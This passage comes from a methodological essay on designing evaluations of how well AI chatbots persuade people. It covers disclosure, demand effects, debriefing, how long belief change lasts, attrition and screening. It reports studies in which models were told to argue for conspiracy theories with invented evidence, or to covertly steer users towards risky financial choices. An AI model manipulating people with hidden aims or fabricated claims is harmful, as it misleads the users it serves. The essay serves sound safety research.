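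Everyone in such a study would still have joined a survey panel, where choosing to talk about a policy takes little effort. A team could get closer to everyday choices by advertising the political chatbot, as Chen and colleagues did on Meta, and randomly assigning people who clicked to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. Chen and colleagues counted the people who started talking, but estimated the effect on them using results from Prolific participants. Random assignment after the click would have let them measure that effect directly.

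## What participants are told: cover stories, disclosure and answers meant to please

Someone who agrees to chat about the car-free centre may not know that the chatbot will argue for it. Researchers can hide four things from participants in a persuasion study: what the study is for, that their conversation partner is an AI, that the partner has instructions to persuade them, and that some of its claims may be false. The Zurich team hid all of these from Reddit users. Lin and colleagues told voters they were talking to an AI but hid its aim.

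Teams hide this information because participants who know it might answer differently. The table shows how disclosure might change the measured effect, depending on participants' initial views.

| What the team reveals | Opponents | Neutral people |
|---|---|---|
| The study's purpose | Little change, because obliging the researcher means giving up a view | Larger effect, because obliging costs them nothing |
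| That the partner is an AI | Larger effect if they argue back less, smaller if they distrust AI | Little change, because they had little to argue for |
| That the partner is trying to persuade them | Smaller effect, though the partner's first reply may already have given this away | Smaller effect, because they may have taken the partner for an impartial guide |
| That some claims may be false | Smaller effect, because they have an excuse to dismiss the evidence | Smaller effect, if the warning makes them check |

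Most experiments on disclosure don't report opponents and neutral people separately, so they test these expectations only in part.

### Participants who try to help

Someone with no opinion on green belt housing can please the researcher by moving their answer from 50 to 60, and they give up nothing by doing so. The delivery driver would have to disown her campaign to do the same, if only in a survey. So if demand effects are common, a sample full of neutral people would make a model look more persuasive than it is.

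Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants behave like this. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them, chosen at random, the hypothesis. In one experiment, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. Some read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech, which usually makes readers more willing to allow the rally. This version didn't have a larger effect on people who knew that the researchers expected this effect, although it should have if participants like to help. Knowing the hypothesis didn't increase the effects in the other experiments either.

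Mummolo and Peterson also offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among Mechanical Turk workers, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and by about 5 points in one about welfare. It made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. Some participants can evidently adjust their answers to support a hypothesis when they are paid to, but they don't seem to do so without payment.

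Inattention may also explain the missing demand effects, as *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, discusses. Many participants couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list even after the researchers had stated it. Inattention is unlikely to protect a persuasion evaluation from demand effects, because participants have to read and answer a chatbot for several minutes. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions, between 76 and 80 per cent of participants could correctly recall after the conversation which bias the researchers had mentioned beforehand, or that they had mentioned none.

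*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) reports similar tests with about 19,000 people, using 11 tasks from economics, such as sharing money with a stranger. Some participants read that the researchers expected them to give, work or invest more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected less. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or 0.6 when participants read that they would be doing the researchers a favour. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 and the push is equally strong in both directions, a hint would move answers by about 2 points and a request for a favour by about 9, which is as large as many of the persuasion effects in this field.

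Neither project tested a long conversation. Mummolo and Peterson thought online surveys were fairly safe partly because no researcher is present to give hints, but a persuasive chatbot gives them in every message. Participants also usually answer the same question twice, so they know exactly which change they are reporting. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that the main evidence that this is harmless comes from just six experiments, all with convenience samples.

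A team could check for demand effects in its own study with the method of de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth. It would tell half the participants in each group that it expects them to end up agreeing more with the car-free centre, and the other half that it expects them to agree less. Suppose the average ratings come out like this:

| | Told to expect more agreement | Told to expect less agreement |
|---|---|---|
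| Persuasive chatbot | 60 | 57 |
| Cooking chatbot | 51 | 49 |

The smallest plausible effect is 57 − 51, or 6 points, and the largest is 60 − 49, or 11. These limits hold only if the hints are stronger than any pressure participants already felt. That is a safe assumption for a short task, but a one-sentence hint may be weaker than the pressure created by ten minutes of argument. An evaluator would do better to use the favour wording and accept wider limits.

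De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this research in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that demand effects are likely to have limited impact and that good design normally deals with them. This is probably right for ordinary surveys, but it is still a guess for conversations with a persuasive model.

### Whether the partner is an AI

Telling people that they are talking to an AI can make it more persuasive, even though one might expect them to trust a machine less than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, and it was instructed to argue against each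 participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

Tomaino traces this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. If that is the explanation, telling participants that their partner is an AI should matter most for opponents, because neutral people have no position to defend. But few people care much about when others exercise. The delivery driver is defending a campaign and not just trying to win over her partner, so she might argue with a chatbot anyway.

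In studies of beliefs that people have more reason to defend, it made little difference whether they thought they were talking to an AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conspiracy believers changed their minds whether or not they thought their partner was an AI. Those who thought it was an AI wrote in slightly simpler and less varied language, so they may have put less effort into the argument. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, researchers who ran another study of false beliefs write that they found little evidence that ChatGPT persuaded people because it was an AI.

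Salvi and colleagues' debates seem to support Tomaino. According to Reason, participants who believed they were debating an AI ended up agreeing with their opponent more than those who believed it was human. However, participants formed these beliefs themselves, so something else, such as polished arguments, could have both persuaded them and revealed that their opponent was an AI.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers labelled the message as the work of an expert AI or a human policy expert, or gave it no label. The messages shifted participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92 per cent of the participants who saw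 a label believed it. This is compatible with Tomaino's findings, because participants can't argue back with a written message. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* adds that the researchers collected the data in 2024 and that the texts were deliberately factual, so labels might have more effect today or on emotional appeals.

Telling participants that they are talking to an AI seems unlikely to make a model look much less persuasive, and may make it look more persuasive. A team that pretends its chatbot is human could therefore understate how well the model would persuade people who know it is an AI.

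### Warnings about aim and slant

Psychologists call it *forewarning* when people learn in advance that someone will try to persuade them. The warning should give them a reason to look for tricks and prepare objections. A participant who disagrees with the model's position can usually tell from its first reply which side it is on, so a forewarning gives her less new information, but she also has more objections ready to use.

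DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a related warning, about political slant. Their participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, for instance that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT argued against that view over three rounds. Before the conversation, participants saw one of these:

- no message
- a note that AI systems may still be biased, despite efforts to make them balanced
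- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed
- the same warning, plus a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party and details of his donations or political statements

The researchers used only real photographs and true facts. Because Altman has given money to both sides, the researchers could make him look like an opponent to either one.

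Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message. It fell by 0.93 points with the shorter warning and 0.86 with the longer one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 per cent respectively. Among people who saw no message, 34 per cent abandoned their view completely, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the longer warning. The general note about bias had no measurable effect.

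Everyone in this study started out disagreeing with the view the AI argued for, and no one had a conversation without persuasion. Because the team selected people who agreed with a misconception, some of the fall in their agreement was probably regression to the mean. If regression accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, the longer warning reduced persuasion from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34 per cent instead of the uncorrected 28 per cent.

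The transcripts suggest that the warning worked by prompting participants to push back. Those who saw the longer version wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, as theories of motivated reasoning predict. Yet the warning also reduced persuasion among people whose misconception went against their own party's position. For instance, a Republican who liked rent control might hear a supposedly left-leaning chatbot argue against it. The argument should have been more credible because the chatbot seemed to be arguing against its own side. People apparently discounted the source without considering which position its bias would favor.

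DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people who disliked the other party more and less. This is only indirect evidence about how strongly people held their economic views.

A warning can reduce persuasion without mentioning a party. In two experiments, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The 3,208 American participants then discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the view of anyone who had answered below 40 or above 60 on a 100-point scale, and took a random side with everyone else. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent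 (margin of error 37 to 60 per cent), which was only about 2 points. Orchinik and Rand did not report whether the warning protected people who initially disagreed with the model more than people near the middle, although their data could show it.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which answer the AI had been instructed to steer them towards. This extra detail made no significant difference. It does provide a rough test for demand effects in conversations. If participants wanted to please the researchers, knowing the desired answer should have moved them further towards it, but they moved less than people who had seen no warning. The test is imperfect because people who have just read about manipulation may think the researchers want them to resist.

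### Flagging tactics during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, went further and labelled the manipulation as it happened. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice without knowing it had a harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a tag to see the flagged phrase and the hidden motive it might serve.

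Belief in the statement the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without the tags and by 3.3 points with them, a 78 per cent smaller rise. Smith and colleagues found an effect of 0.50 standard deviations, compared with average effects of 0.35 to 0.43 in an earlier meta-analysis they cite on forewarning and similar techniques.

The participants were doubtful and unsure rather than firmly opposed. The system let each of them choose from the topics on which they had given the lowest ratings for both belief and confidence, and their average starting belief was about 36, which left plenty of room to rise. Picking each person's lowest ratings also makes regression to the mean likely. If regression accounted for 3 points of each increase, the tags reduced the chatbot's effect from 12.3 points to 0.3.

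Demand effects could have worked in the other direction here, because few people want to report following advice that the screen has labelled manipulative. Some may therefore have understated how much they had changed their minds. Smith and colleagues also had an advantage that a real warning system would lack, because the chatbot recorded its planned tactic before each reply. When they asked another language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly matched those of human judges.

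The protection was greatest among these unsure people, at 78 per cent, compared with 48 per cent in Orchinik and Rand's mostly opposed sample and 28 per cent among the opponents in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study. Neutral people may learn more from disclosure, but a running commentary is also a much stronger warning than a paragraph beforehand, so the differences may have nothing to do with prior views. Disclosing the AI's aim made no detectable difference in *Just the facts*, so people may react more to a suggestion that a model is biased or manipulative than to hearing that it will argue with them.

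### Claims that may be false

Researchers who let a model invent evidence usually tell participants only afterwards. Telling them in advance which claims are false would defeat the purpose, but a team could warn them that some claims might be false. Opponents could use this warning as an excuse to reject every claim, including the true ones, while neutral people might not know which claims to doubt.

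There is little direct evidence on which warnings make people more cautious. The general note in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study advised people to treat AI systems as helpful tools, not definitive sources of truth, and it did not measurably protect anyone. Orchinik and Rand's warning said that a model can be inaccurate and can also have motives for misleading people. The comparison suggests that mentioning a possible motive makes people more cautious than mentioning a possible mistake, though the two studies used different topics.

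A vague warning might make a false claim more believable. The Debrief reports on an experiment in which a label disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible. The experiment measured perceived credibility, not whether anyone changed their mind. If the same effect also occurred in a persuasion evaluation, disclosing the AI would make a model arguing for false claims look more dangerous and one arguing for true claims look less persuasive.

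### When a cover story is worth its cost

Whether to tell participants the chatbot's aim depends on the situation the test is meant to represent. Hiding the aim of a campaign's openly partisan chatbot produces an effect that the campaign could not achieve. But if the team is studying an assistant that secretly steers its users, revealing the aim would remove the danger they want to measure. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, treat concealment as one of the main features that separate manipulation from persuasion, and they didn't tell their 1,035 participants about the chatbot's hidden incentives until the end.

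Concealing a study's purpose is harder to justify than Google DeepMind's use of invented charities and products, which protected participants from harm. Researchers can instead give a true but incomplete description, such as "a study of conversations with AI about local issues", which reveals little about what is being tested. Mummolo and Peterson's results also suggest that researchers often deceive people to prevent a demand effect that wouldn't have occurred.

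Researchers rarely have a good reason to claim that an AI is human, either. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-generated content may not change its persuasiveness* notes that the EU's AI Act requires organisations to label the AI-generated content they use. Criminals will ignore this requirement, and a study of covert propaganda may need to leave its AI content unlabelled too. A study that compares models with human persuaders can truthfully tell participants that their partner may be an AI or a human.

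Any of these omissions weakens consent, because people can't agree to a risk they don't know about. A partial solution is to tell everyone at the start that the study withholds some details and that the AI may try to influence them. But this could reduce the persuasion being measured, since Orchinik and Rand found that a warning not much stronger halved the effect. Participants may read a consent form less carefully than a warning just before the chat, but evaluators should still publish the exact wording. A modest effect on people who were warned doesn't show that the model would be harmless without a warning.

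The timing of disclosure also affects who takes part. If the advertisement mentions a chatbot that argues with people, the driver may never sign up, while people who enjoy debating will. If the warning comes after the first rating, the team can see who leaves. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9 per cent of people who got no warning dropped out, compared with 10.3 per cent of those who got the general warning and 11.6 per cent of those whose warning named the AI's aim. These differences could be due to chance, but if the firmest opponents are the ones who leave, disclosure will change the sample as well as the answers.

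Deception can also reduce trust. Smith and colleagues found that participants trusted AI assistants in general less after learning what the chatbot had been doing, whether or not they had seen the tags. Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI. Some loss of trust may be healthy, but it could affect later evaluations, because many teams recruit from the same few panels. A participant who learns that a friendly adviser was secretly promoting risky investments may be suspicious of the chatbot in her next study, making it look less persuasive than it would be with people who had never taken part in such a study.

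## Debriefing and how long belief change lasts

Researchers usually debrief participants a few minutes after their last rating and tell them what the chatbot was doing. If the chatbot has convinced a participant that a vaccine is dangerous, they have to correct that belief before she leaves, because she might cancel a vaccination appointment the next day. But once they correct it, they can't find out how long it would have lasted.

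Teams can wait weeks before surveying participants again only when waiting does little harm. Most long follow-ups therefore concern policy opinions, which aren't true or false in the way a claim about a vaccine is, or debunking, which leaves people better informed. There is very little evidence on how long people keep a harmful false belief that a model has given them, which is what a safety evaluator would most like to know.

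Conversations about policy can also leave participants with false beliefs. In the 2025 experiments on British policy by Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 per cent of the models' claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking. A participant who came to support building on the green belt may have been persuaded by a wrong figure. Unless the team corrects it, she will still have it in mind when the follow-up survey arrives.

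### What a debriefing contains

Argyle and colleagues debriefed participants straight after the last questions and ended the study there. Lin and colleagues told voters that the AI had instructions to change their preference and their interest in voting, and that they shouldn't treat its messages as impartial advice. They also pointed voters to official election websites and non-partisan fact-checkers, where they could check the claims.

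Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did more to make sure participants understood the explanation. They showed them a video and a written text, then gave them a comprehension quiz. Participants in the finance study learned that no investment had taken place. Once a participant knows that a sleep supplement doesn't exist, her preference for it can hardly hurt her. But the policy questions were about real issues, and a quiz can show that someone understood what Gemini was doing without showing whether her opinion of Medicaid work requirements has gone back to where it was. Participants didn't rate the policies again after the debriefing, which was the last step.

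Costello and colleagues did take another rating in their 2026 experiments, in which models argued for conspiracy theories with invented evidence. Participants had agreed at the start that the information might not be accurate. Afterwards, those who had heard the case for a theory went through a correction in two stages:

1. They read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims.
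2. They talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and the first model's instructions. Its task was to find and rebut each false claim.

One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Her confidence rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

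The table shows the average change from the starting rating in the first two experiments, in points out of 100. The last column covers participants who heard only the case against their theory.

| Experiment | After the case for the theory | After the correction | After the case against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

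The correction cut belief by 19.2 points in Costello and colleagues' first experiment and 15.4 in their second, so participants ended up believing the theory less than when they arrived. It also reversed the effect of the newer models in the fourth experiment, even though GPT-4o still delivered the correction.

That is reassuring, but the starting rating is a lenient standard. Relative to their starting ratings, corrected participants still ended about 6 points higher in the first experiment, and about 10 points higher in the second, than people who had heard only the case against their theory. Some of the false persuasion may have survived the correction. Rebutting particular claims may also be less persuasive than a conversation designed to refute the whole theory.

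The third rating is also unusually open to demand effects. Participants gave it just after confirming that the AI had probably misled them, when few people would want to admit that they still believed it.

The correction may also have left other changes in place. In the first experiment, hearing the case for one theory also raised belief in theories that nobody had discussed, and trust in AI rose by half a point on a seven-point scale. The team didn't measure either again after the correction, so we don't know whether they went back down.

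Rebutting false claims is less useful when a model misleads people with true ones. In the third experiment, where GPT-4o was told to be truthful, only about 6 per cent of its claims supporting the theories were false. A conversation contained around 12 checkable claims, so the second chatbot had, on average, less than one false claim to rebut. A better correction would also supply the context that the first model left out.

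Still, correcting claims one by one seems much better than giving a general notice. In their 2026 study with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People told only that "some claims were false" probably can't tell which ones to forget.

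### Beliefs that survive a correction

People can accept that information was false and still hold the beliefs it gave them. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores made up in advance. Even after the researchers revealed this, students given high scores rated their own ability at the task higher than students given low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which also explained why false impressions tend to persist, worked much better.

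Later research on the *continued influence effect* found something similar with news. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that a warehouse fire might have started near paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard. They later learned that the cupboard had been empty, but many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The correction worked better when it gave another cause, such as arson.

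The two-stage correction in the conspiracy study avoids the main weakness of those early debriefings because it gives people reasons and often a replacement explanation. The participant who feared chemical spraying, for example, learned that the trails are condensation. But Ross and his colleagues worried about beliefs that outlast the experiment, and Costello and colleagues took their last rating on the same day, so they could not tell whether the correction lasted.

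The closest evidence comes from teaching. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI dialogue with a textbook for correcting myths. The dialogue worked better at first, but within two months its users had lost more of their gains than the textbook readers, and most of the advantage was gone. Both groups still did better than a control group. This suggests that a chatbot's correction can last, but that testing people soon afterwards may overstate its lasting effect.

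Fading matters more for a debriefing than for ordinary teaching, because the persuasion and the correction may fade at different speeds. If their effects simply add up, then in the first conspiracy experiment:

later change in belief = 13.6 × share of persuasion left − 19.2 × share of correction left

If 40 per cent of both the persuasion's effect and the correction's effect is left after a month, belief is still about 2 points below its starting level. If 40 per cent of the persuasion's effect is left but only 25 per cent of the correction's, belief is 0.6 points above it. On average, the debriefing fails to bring belief back to its starting level if the share of the correction's effect that lasts is less than about 71 per cent of the share of the persuasion's effect that lasts. Nobody has measured either share for these participants.

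### What remains after weeks or months

The main follow-up studies concern claims that teams could leave uncorrected. The table gives the share of participants who returned, where the main results include it, and the share of the immediate effect that remained.

| Study | Type of claim | Interval | Returned | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy believers, 2024 | Debunking of a theory | 2 months | – | No measurable fading |
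| US presidential election, 2024 | Preferred candidate | Over a month | 84% | 34%, or 26% by direct comparison |
| 707 British policy stances, 2025 | Policy view | 1 month | – | 36–42% |
| AI against human persuaders, 2026: AI | Policy view | 5–10 months | 69% | 14% |
| AI against human persuaders, 2026: humans | Policy view | 5–10 months | 69% | 5%, possibly none |

A month after GPT-4o changed their policy views, people retained 36 per cent of the change on a set of ten stances and 42 per cent on a much wider set. Chen and colleagues found similar retention of 40 to 60 per cent after five weeks. So people seem to keep somewhat less than half of a change in their policy views after a month.

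Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, returning to participants in September 2026. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The team had registered the original experiments in advance, but not this follow-up.

Together, these results suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If it lost 60 per cent of what remained every month, only 1 per cent would be left after five months, well below the 14 per cent that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the models and stances differed, but a small part of the change may last a long time.

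Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention, or participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear, can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, since answers given to please a researcher would probably disappear too. If such answers made up 3 of the original 12.9 points, the real effect was 9.9 points, of which 1.9, or 19 per cent, lasted.

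Persuasion's effects on behaviour may fade faster than its effects on opinion. About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, participants got another £1 and could donate any part of it. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Claude's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 15 pence to 1 penny, with a margin of error from 2 pence behind to 5 pence ahead. Even at the top of that range, the lead had shrunk by two-thirds. Some participants may have felt that they had already given.

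The conspiracy believers in the 2024 study stand out because their belief change lasted the full two months. That result predates the correction to the study's data. It may also depend on the participants having heard mostly accurate responses to evidence they had named themselves. Someone who later looks up an accurate rebuttal will find support for it, but won't find any for an invented document. I would therefore not use this result to predict how long a false belief lasts. Even accurate corrections can fade, as the myth study shows.

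Two studies with shorter follow-ups also found no fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, among 400 participants, a conversation with an AI raised intellectual humility (the readiness to accept that one might be wrong) by the same amount immediately and 14 days later. The margin of error on the difference between the two effects was about half the size of the effect, so the later effect could have been anywhere from roughly 50 to 150 per cent of the immediate one. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the gap between a persuasive and a neutral chatbot was slightly larger after two weeks than on the day of the conversation. But that study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely significant.

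All these studies measured how much belief change remained after a single study, but people who use chatbots may return to a subject many times. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of people who discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model over four weeks. Researchers could use such data to test whether each conversation adds to the belief change from the last one or only restores what had faded.

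### How to calculate retention

Lin and colleagues got the 34 per cent for the American election by calculating how well each participant's change straight after the conversation predicted their change a month later. If people kept all of their change, the result would be 1, and if they kept none, it should be 0. The figure needs particular care because it doesn't come from comparing the groups that had talked to the two chatbots, although Vargiu and Nai take it as an answer to critics who suspected that the shifts were volatile.

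Careless answers can distort this calculation. Suppose a Trump supporter whose usual answer is 85 carelessly enters 90 before the conversation, then 85 both just after it and a month later. She seems to have moved 5 points towards Harris and kept all 5, although her opinion never changed. If every change in the data came from slips like this, the method would show retention of about 50 per cent, because half of the apparent change would come from slips in the first rating, which look permanent, and half from slips in the second, which look temporary. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first rating, but this barely helps when ratings are fairly reliable. The method also gave the right answers when they tested it on simulated data, but the simulated first ratings contained no errors.

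A direct comparison of the two groups avoids the problem. It gave a difference in candidate preference of less than 1 point out of 100, which was 26 per cent of the original difference and not statistically significant. The comparison of stated votes was even less conclusive. The gap in support for Harris was almost unchanged at 3.0 points, while the gap in support for Trump had fallen from 2.2 points to nearly zero. Each of these had a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The American effects were so small initially that 2,000 people were too few to show how much of them lasted.

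### People who do not come back

Some participants ignore the invitation to a follow-up. This loss, called *attrition*, distorts estimates of how much belief change lasts if the people who return have kept more or less of their new view than those who don't.

Suppose a model moves 100 people by 10 points each. A month later, 50 of them have kept the whole change and the other 50 have lost all of it, so true retention is 50 per cent. If 45 of those who kept the change return for the follow-up but only 25 of the others do, the average change among those 70 people is 6.4 points, and measured retention is 64 per cent.

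A team can *reweight* the answers so that the people who return resemble the original sample:

weight = 1 ÷ probability that a person of this type returns

If 80 per cent of supporters return but only 40 per cent of opponents, each returning supporter counts 1.25 times and each returning opponent 2.5 times. This restores the balance between the two sides, but it assumes that the opponents who returned are like those who didn't, which the team can't check.

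*Bounds* make fewer assumptions and give a range instead of a single answer. If 80 per cent of the persuaded group return but only 70 per cent of the control group do, an eighth of those who return from the persuaded group would not have returned from the control group. The team removes the eighth with the highest ratings to get the smallest plausible effect, then removes the eighth with the lowest ratings instead to get the largest. The true effect on people who would have returned from either group lies in between, as long as the persuasive conversation didn't make some people more likely to return and others less likely.

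In the 2026 follow-up, people who had talked to a model and people who had talked to a human returned at similar rates. The models' lead of 1.5 points remained under both reweighting and bounds. These results are good evidence that the models still had a larger effect than the humans, but weaker evidence for the exact retention figure of 14 per cent, which also depends on the control group.

Lin and colleagues used a harsher test, assuming that everyone who failed to return had fully reverted to their first rating. This lowered their estimate from 34 to 25 per cent. In this study too, people returned at similar rates whichever of the two chatbots they had talked to.

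Equal return rates make a comparison fair, but the result still describes only the people who return. The delivery driver might refuse a second survey whether her first conversation was about car-free streets or cooking, and both groups would then lose people like her.

### Do opponents keep their new views?

The follow-ups provide little evidence on whether opponents and neutral people retain belief change differently. Lin and colleagues found no clear sign that retention depended on how closely people followed the news or whether they remembered the conversation. They didn't test whether it depended on which side people had started on. Both studies of British policy views report retention for their participants as a whole.

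Belief change could last longer or shorter in opponents than in neutral people. An opponent returns to the friends and newspapers that shaped her old view, as the driver would when she rejoined her fellow campaigners the next day. A neutral person has no old view to return to, but she may care so little that she forgets the argument. The conspiracy believers in the 2024 study all disagreed with the model and kept their new views, so disagreement alone doesn't make a change short-lived.

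Regression to the mean can make opponents' changes look more durable than they are, so any comparison of the groups has to allow for it. In the earlier example, the opponents' average rose from 15 to 30, with 7 points due to regression and 8 to persuasion. If 2 of those 8 points remain a month later, the average will be 24, which is 9 points above the first rating. Retention will then appear to be 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent, when only 2 of the 8 points of persuasion, or 25 per cent, have lasted. The team can separate the two effects only if it also follows up a control group of opponents.

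Immediate ratings could identify the wrong group as most at risk if some groups keep more of their belief change than others. For example, if opponents move 15 points and keep a fifth of the change, they end up 3 points from where they began. If neutral people move 10 points and keep half, they end up 5 points away.

### Putting off the debriefing

The most direct way to measure how long a false belief lasts is to delay the correction. A delay is hard to justify if the belief could affect someone's health, money or vote. Samia Hurst's condition for research without consent is that researchers inform participants as soon as possible, which would rule out most long delays.

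Attrition makes the ethical problem worse if a team plans to correct people in the follow-up survey, because those who don't return never get the correction. With losses like those in the election and policy studies, that would be 160 to 310 out of every 1,000 people. To reach them, the team would have to send everyone the correction on a fixed date, whether or not they answered the survey, and some people would still never open the message.

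Delaying the debriefing by a day or two would be easier to defend. It would still separate effects that vanish overnight from those that last longer, and nearly all participants would return. But it would suit only claims that nobody is likely to act on before the debriefing.

Without delaying the debriefing, a team can still test whether its effect lasts. It can correct everyone immediately, then ask them about the false claims again a month later, along with a control group that never heard them. If the persuaded group believes the claims more than the control group does, the correction has not lasted, and the team can repeat it. This wouldn't show how long an uncorrected belief lasts, but it would show whether the debriefing protects people, as everyone who runs an evaluation with false claims assumes it does.

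### Harmless substitutes

Another option is to test retention with claims that are harmless if people keep believing them. Google DeepMind's invented funds and supplements worked for a single session, but they would be awkward to use over a month. A participant who searches for her preferred supplement will find that it doesn't exist, and one who has become more interested in risky funds in general might move her real savings.

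Delaying the debriefing is safer when the model persuades people of something obscure. For example, a team could wait a month to correct a belief that one extinct bird flew further than another. But hardly anyone has a firm opinion about extinct birds. Claims harmless enough to leave uncorrected are mostly ones that nobody strongly opposes, so researchers can't use them to measure how long a committed opponent would keep a new belief.

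True claims can fill part of this gap. If traders' takings rose after another city closed its centre to cars, a model could try to convince the driver of that, and the team could follow her up for as long as it liked. The result would apply only to persuasion with true claims. The team could then compare true and false claims about the birds to see whether belief in them fades at the same speed. If it does, the time the driver's belief lasted would be a more reasonable estimate for a false claim about something she cares about.

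## A worked design for testing a model on people who disagree

None of the experiments so far combines a separate measure of attitude strength, a human persuader, a control group that hears no persuasion, and a follow-up of committed opponents. A team could build such a study around the claim that British cities should close their centres to private cars. Plenty of people care about this, and changing their minds about it wouldn't harm them. The team would tell the model to use only true claims, so that participants don't leave with false beliefs. The study would therefore measure honest persuasion, and the same model might shift people's views further if it were allowed to lie.

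### Screening people without revealing what counts

If a paid study advertises for people who oppose car-free centres, some people who have never thought about the subject will claim to oppose them for the fee.

Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, measured how often people misrepresent themselves to qualify for paid studies. About 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers described themselves in surveys that gave them no reason to lie. The researchers later offered the same workers paid studies open only to people with a particular trait.

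| Requirement | Workers who originally met it | Paid participants who had changed their answer to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a cat or a dog | 70% | 24% |
| Owns a cat and a dog | 19% | 71% |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% |
| Is 50 or older | 13% | 43% |
| Was raised Catholic | 30% | 39% |
| Is female | 49% | 25% |

For the last four traits, the researchers also ran a version in which people could take part whatever they answered. No more than 4 per cent of them changed their answer, so forgetting and real changes, such as buying a kayak, explain very little of the problem.

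Lying does the most damage when the trait is rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 panel members are strong opponents, and 15 per cent of the other 800 pretend to be. The study would admit 200 real opponents and 120 impostors, so 38 per cent of its participants would be impostors. If only 50 of the 1,000 were strong opponents, the same rate of lying would raise that share to 74 per cent.

That rate is realistic. In *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (2019), Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues found that between 10.5 and 22.8 per cent of ineligible people in a nationally representative sample of 2,275 Americans lied to get into a paid survey. Larger payments didn't increase the rate, so a team can't assume that a smaller fee would solve the problem.

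Impostors could distort a persuasion study in ways that are hard to predict. In Sharpe Wessling and colleagues' experiments, men posing as women liked pink phone cases more than real women did, apparently because they were acting out a stereotype. Someone posing as an opponent of car-free streets might likewise refuse to change their mind, which would hide the model's effect. Others may forget to pretend and give their real, neutral views.

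The team can avoid most of this by separating the screening from the study, as Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend. It pays everyone the same for a survey of 20 questions on subjects such as school meals, library hours and car-free centres. About a week later, it invites the people it has selected to "a study of conversations about local issues" and hides the study from the rest of the panel. It shouldn't turn people away during the study, because Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, found that people can use an earlier exclusion to work out a study's requirements.

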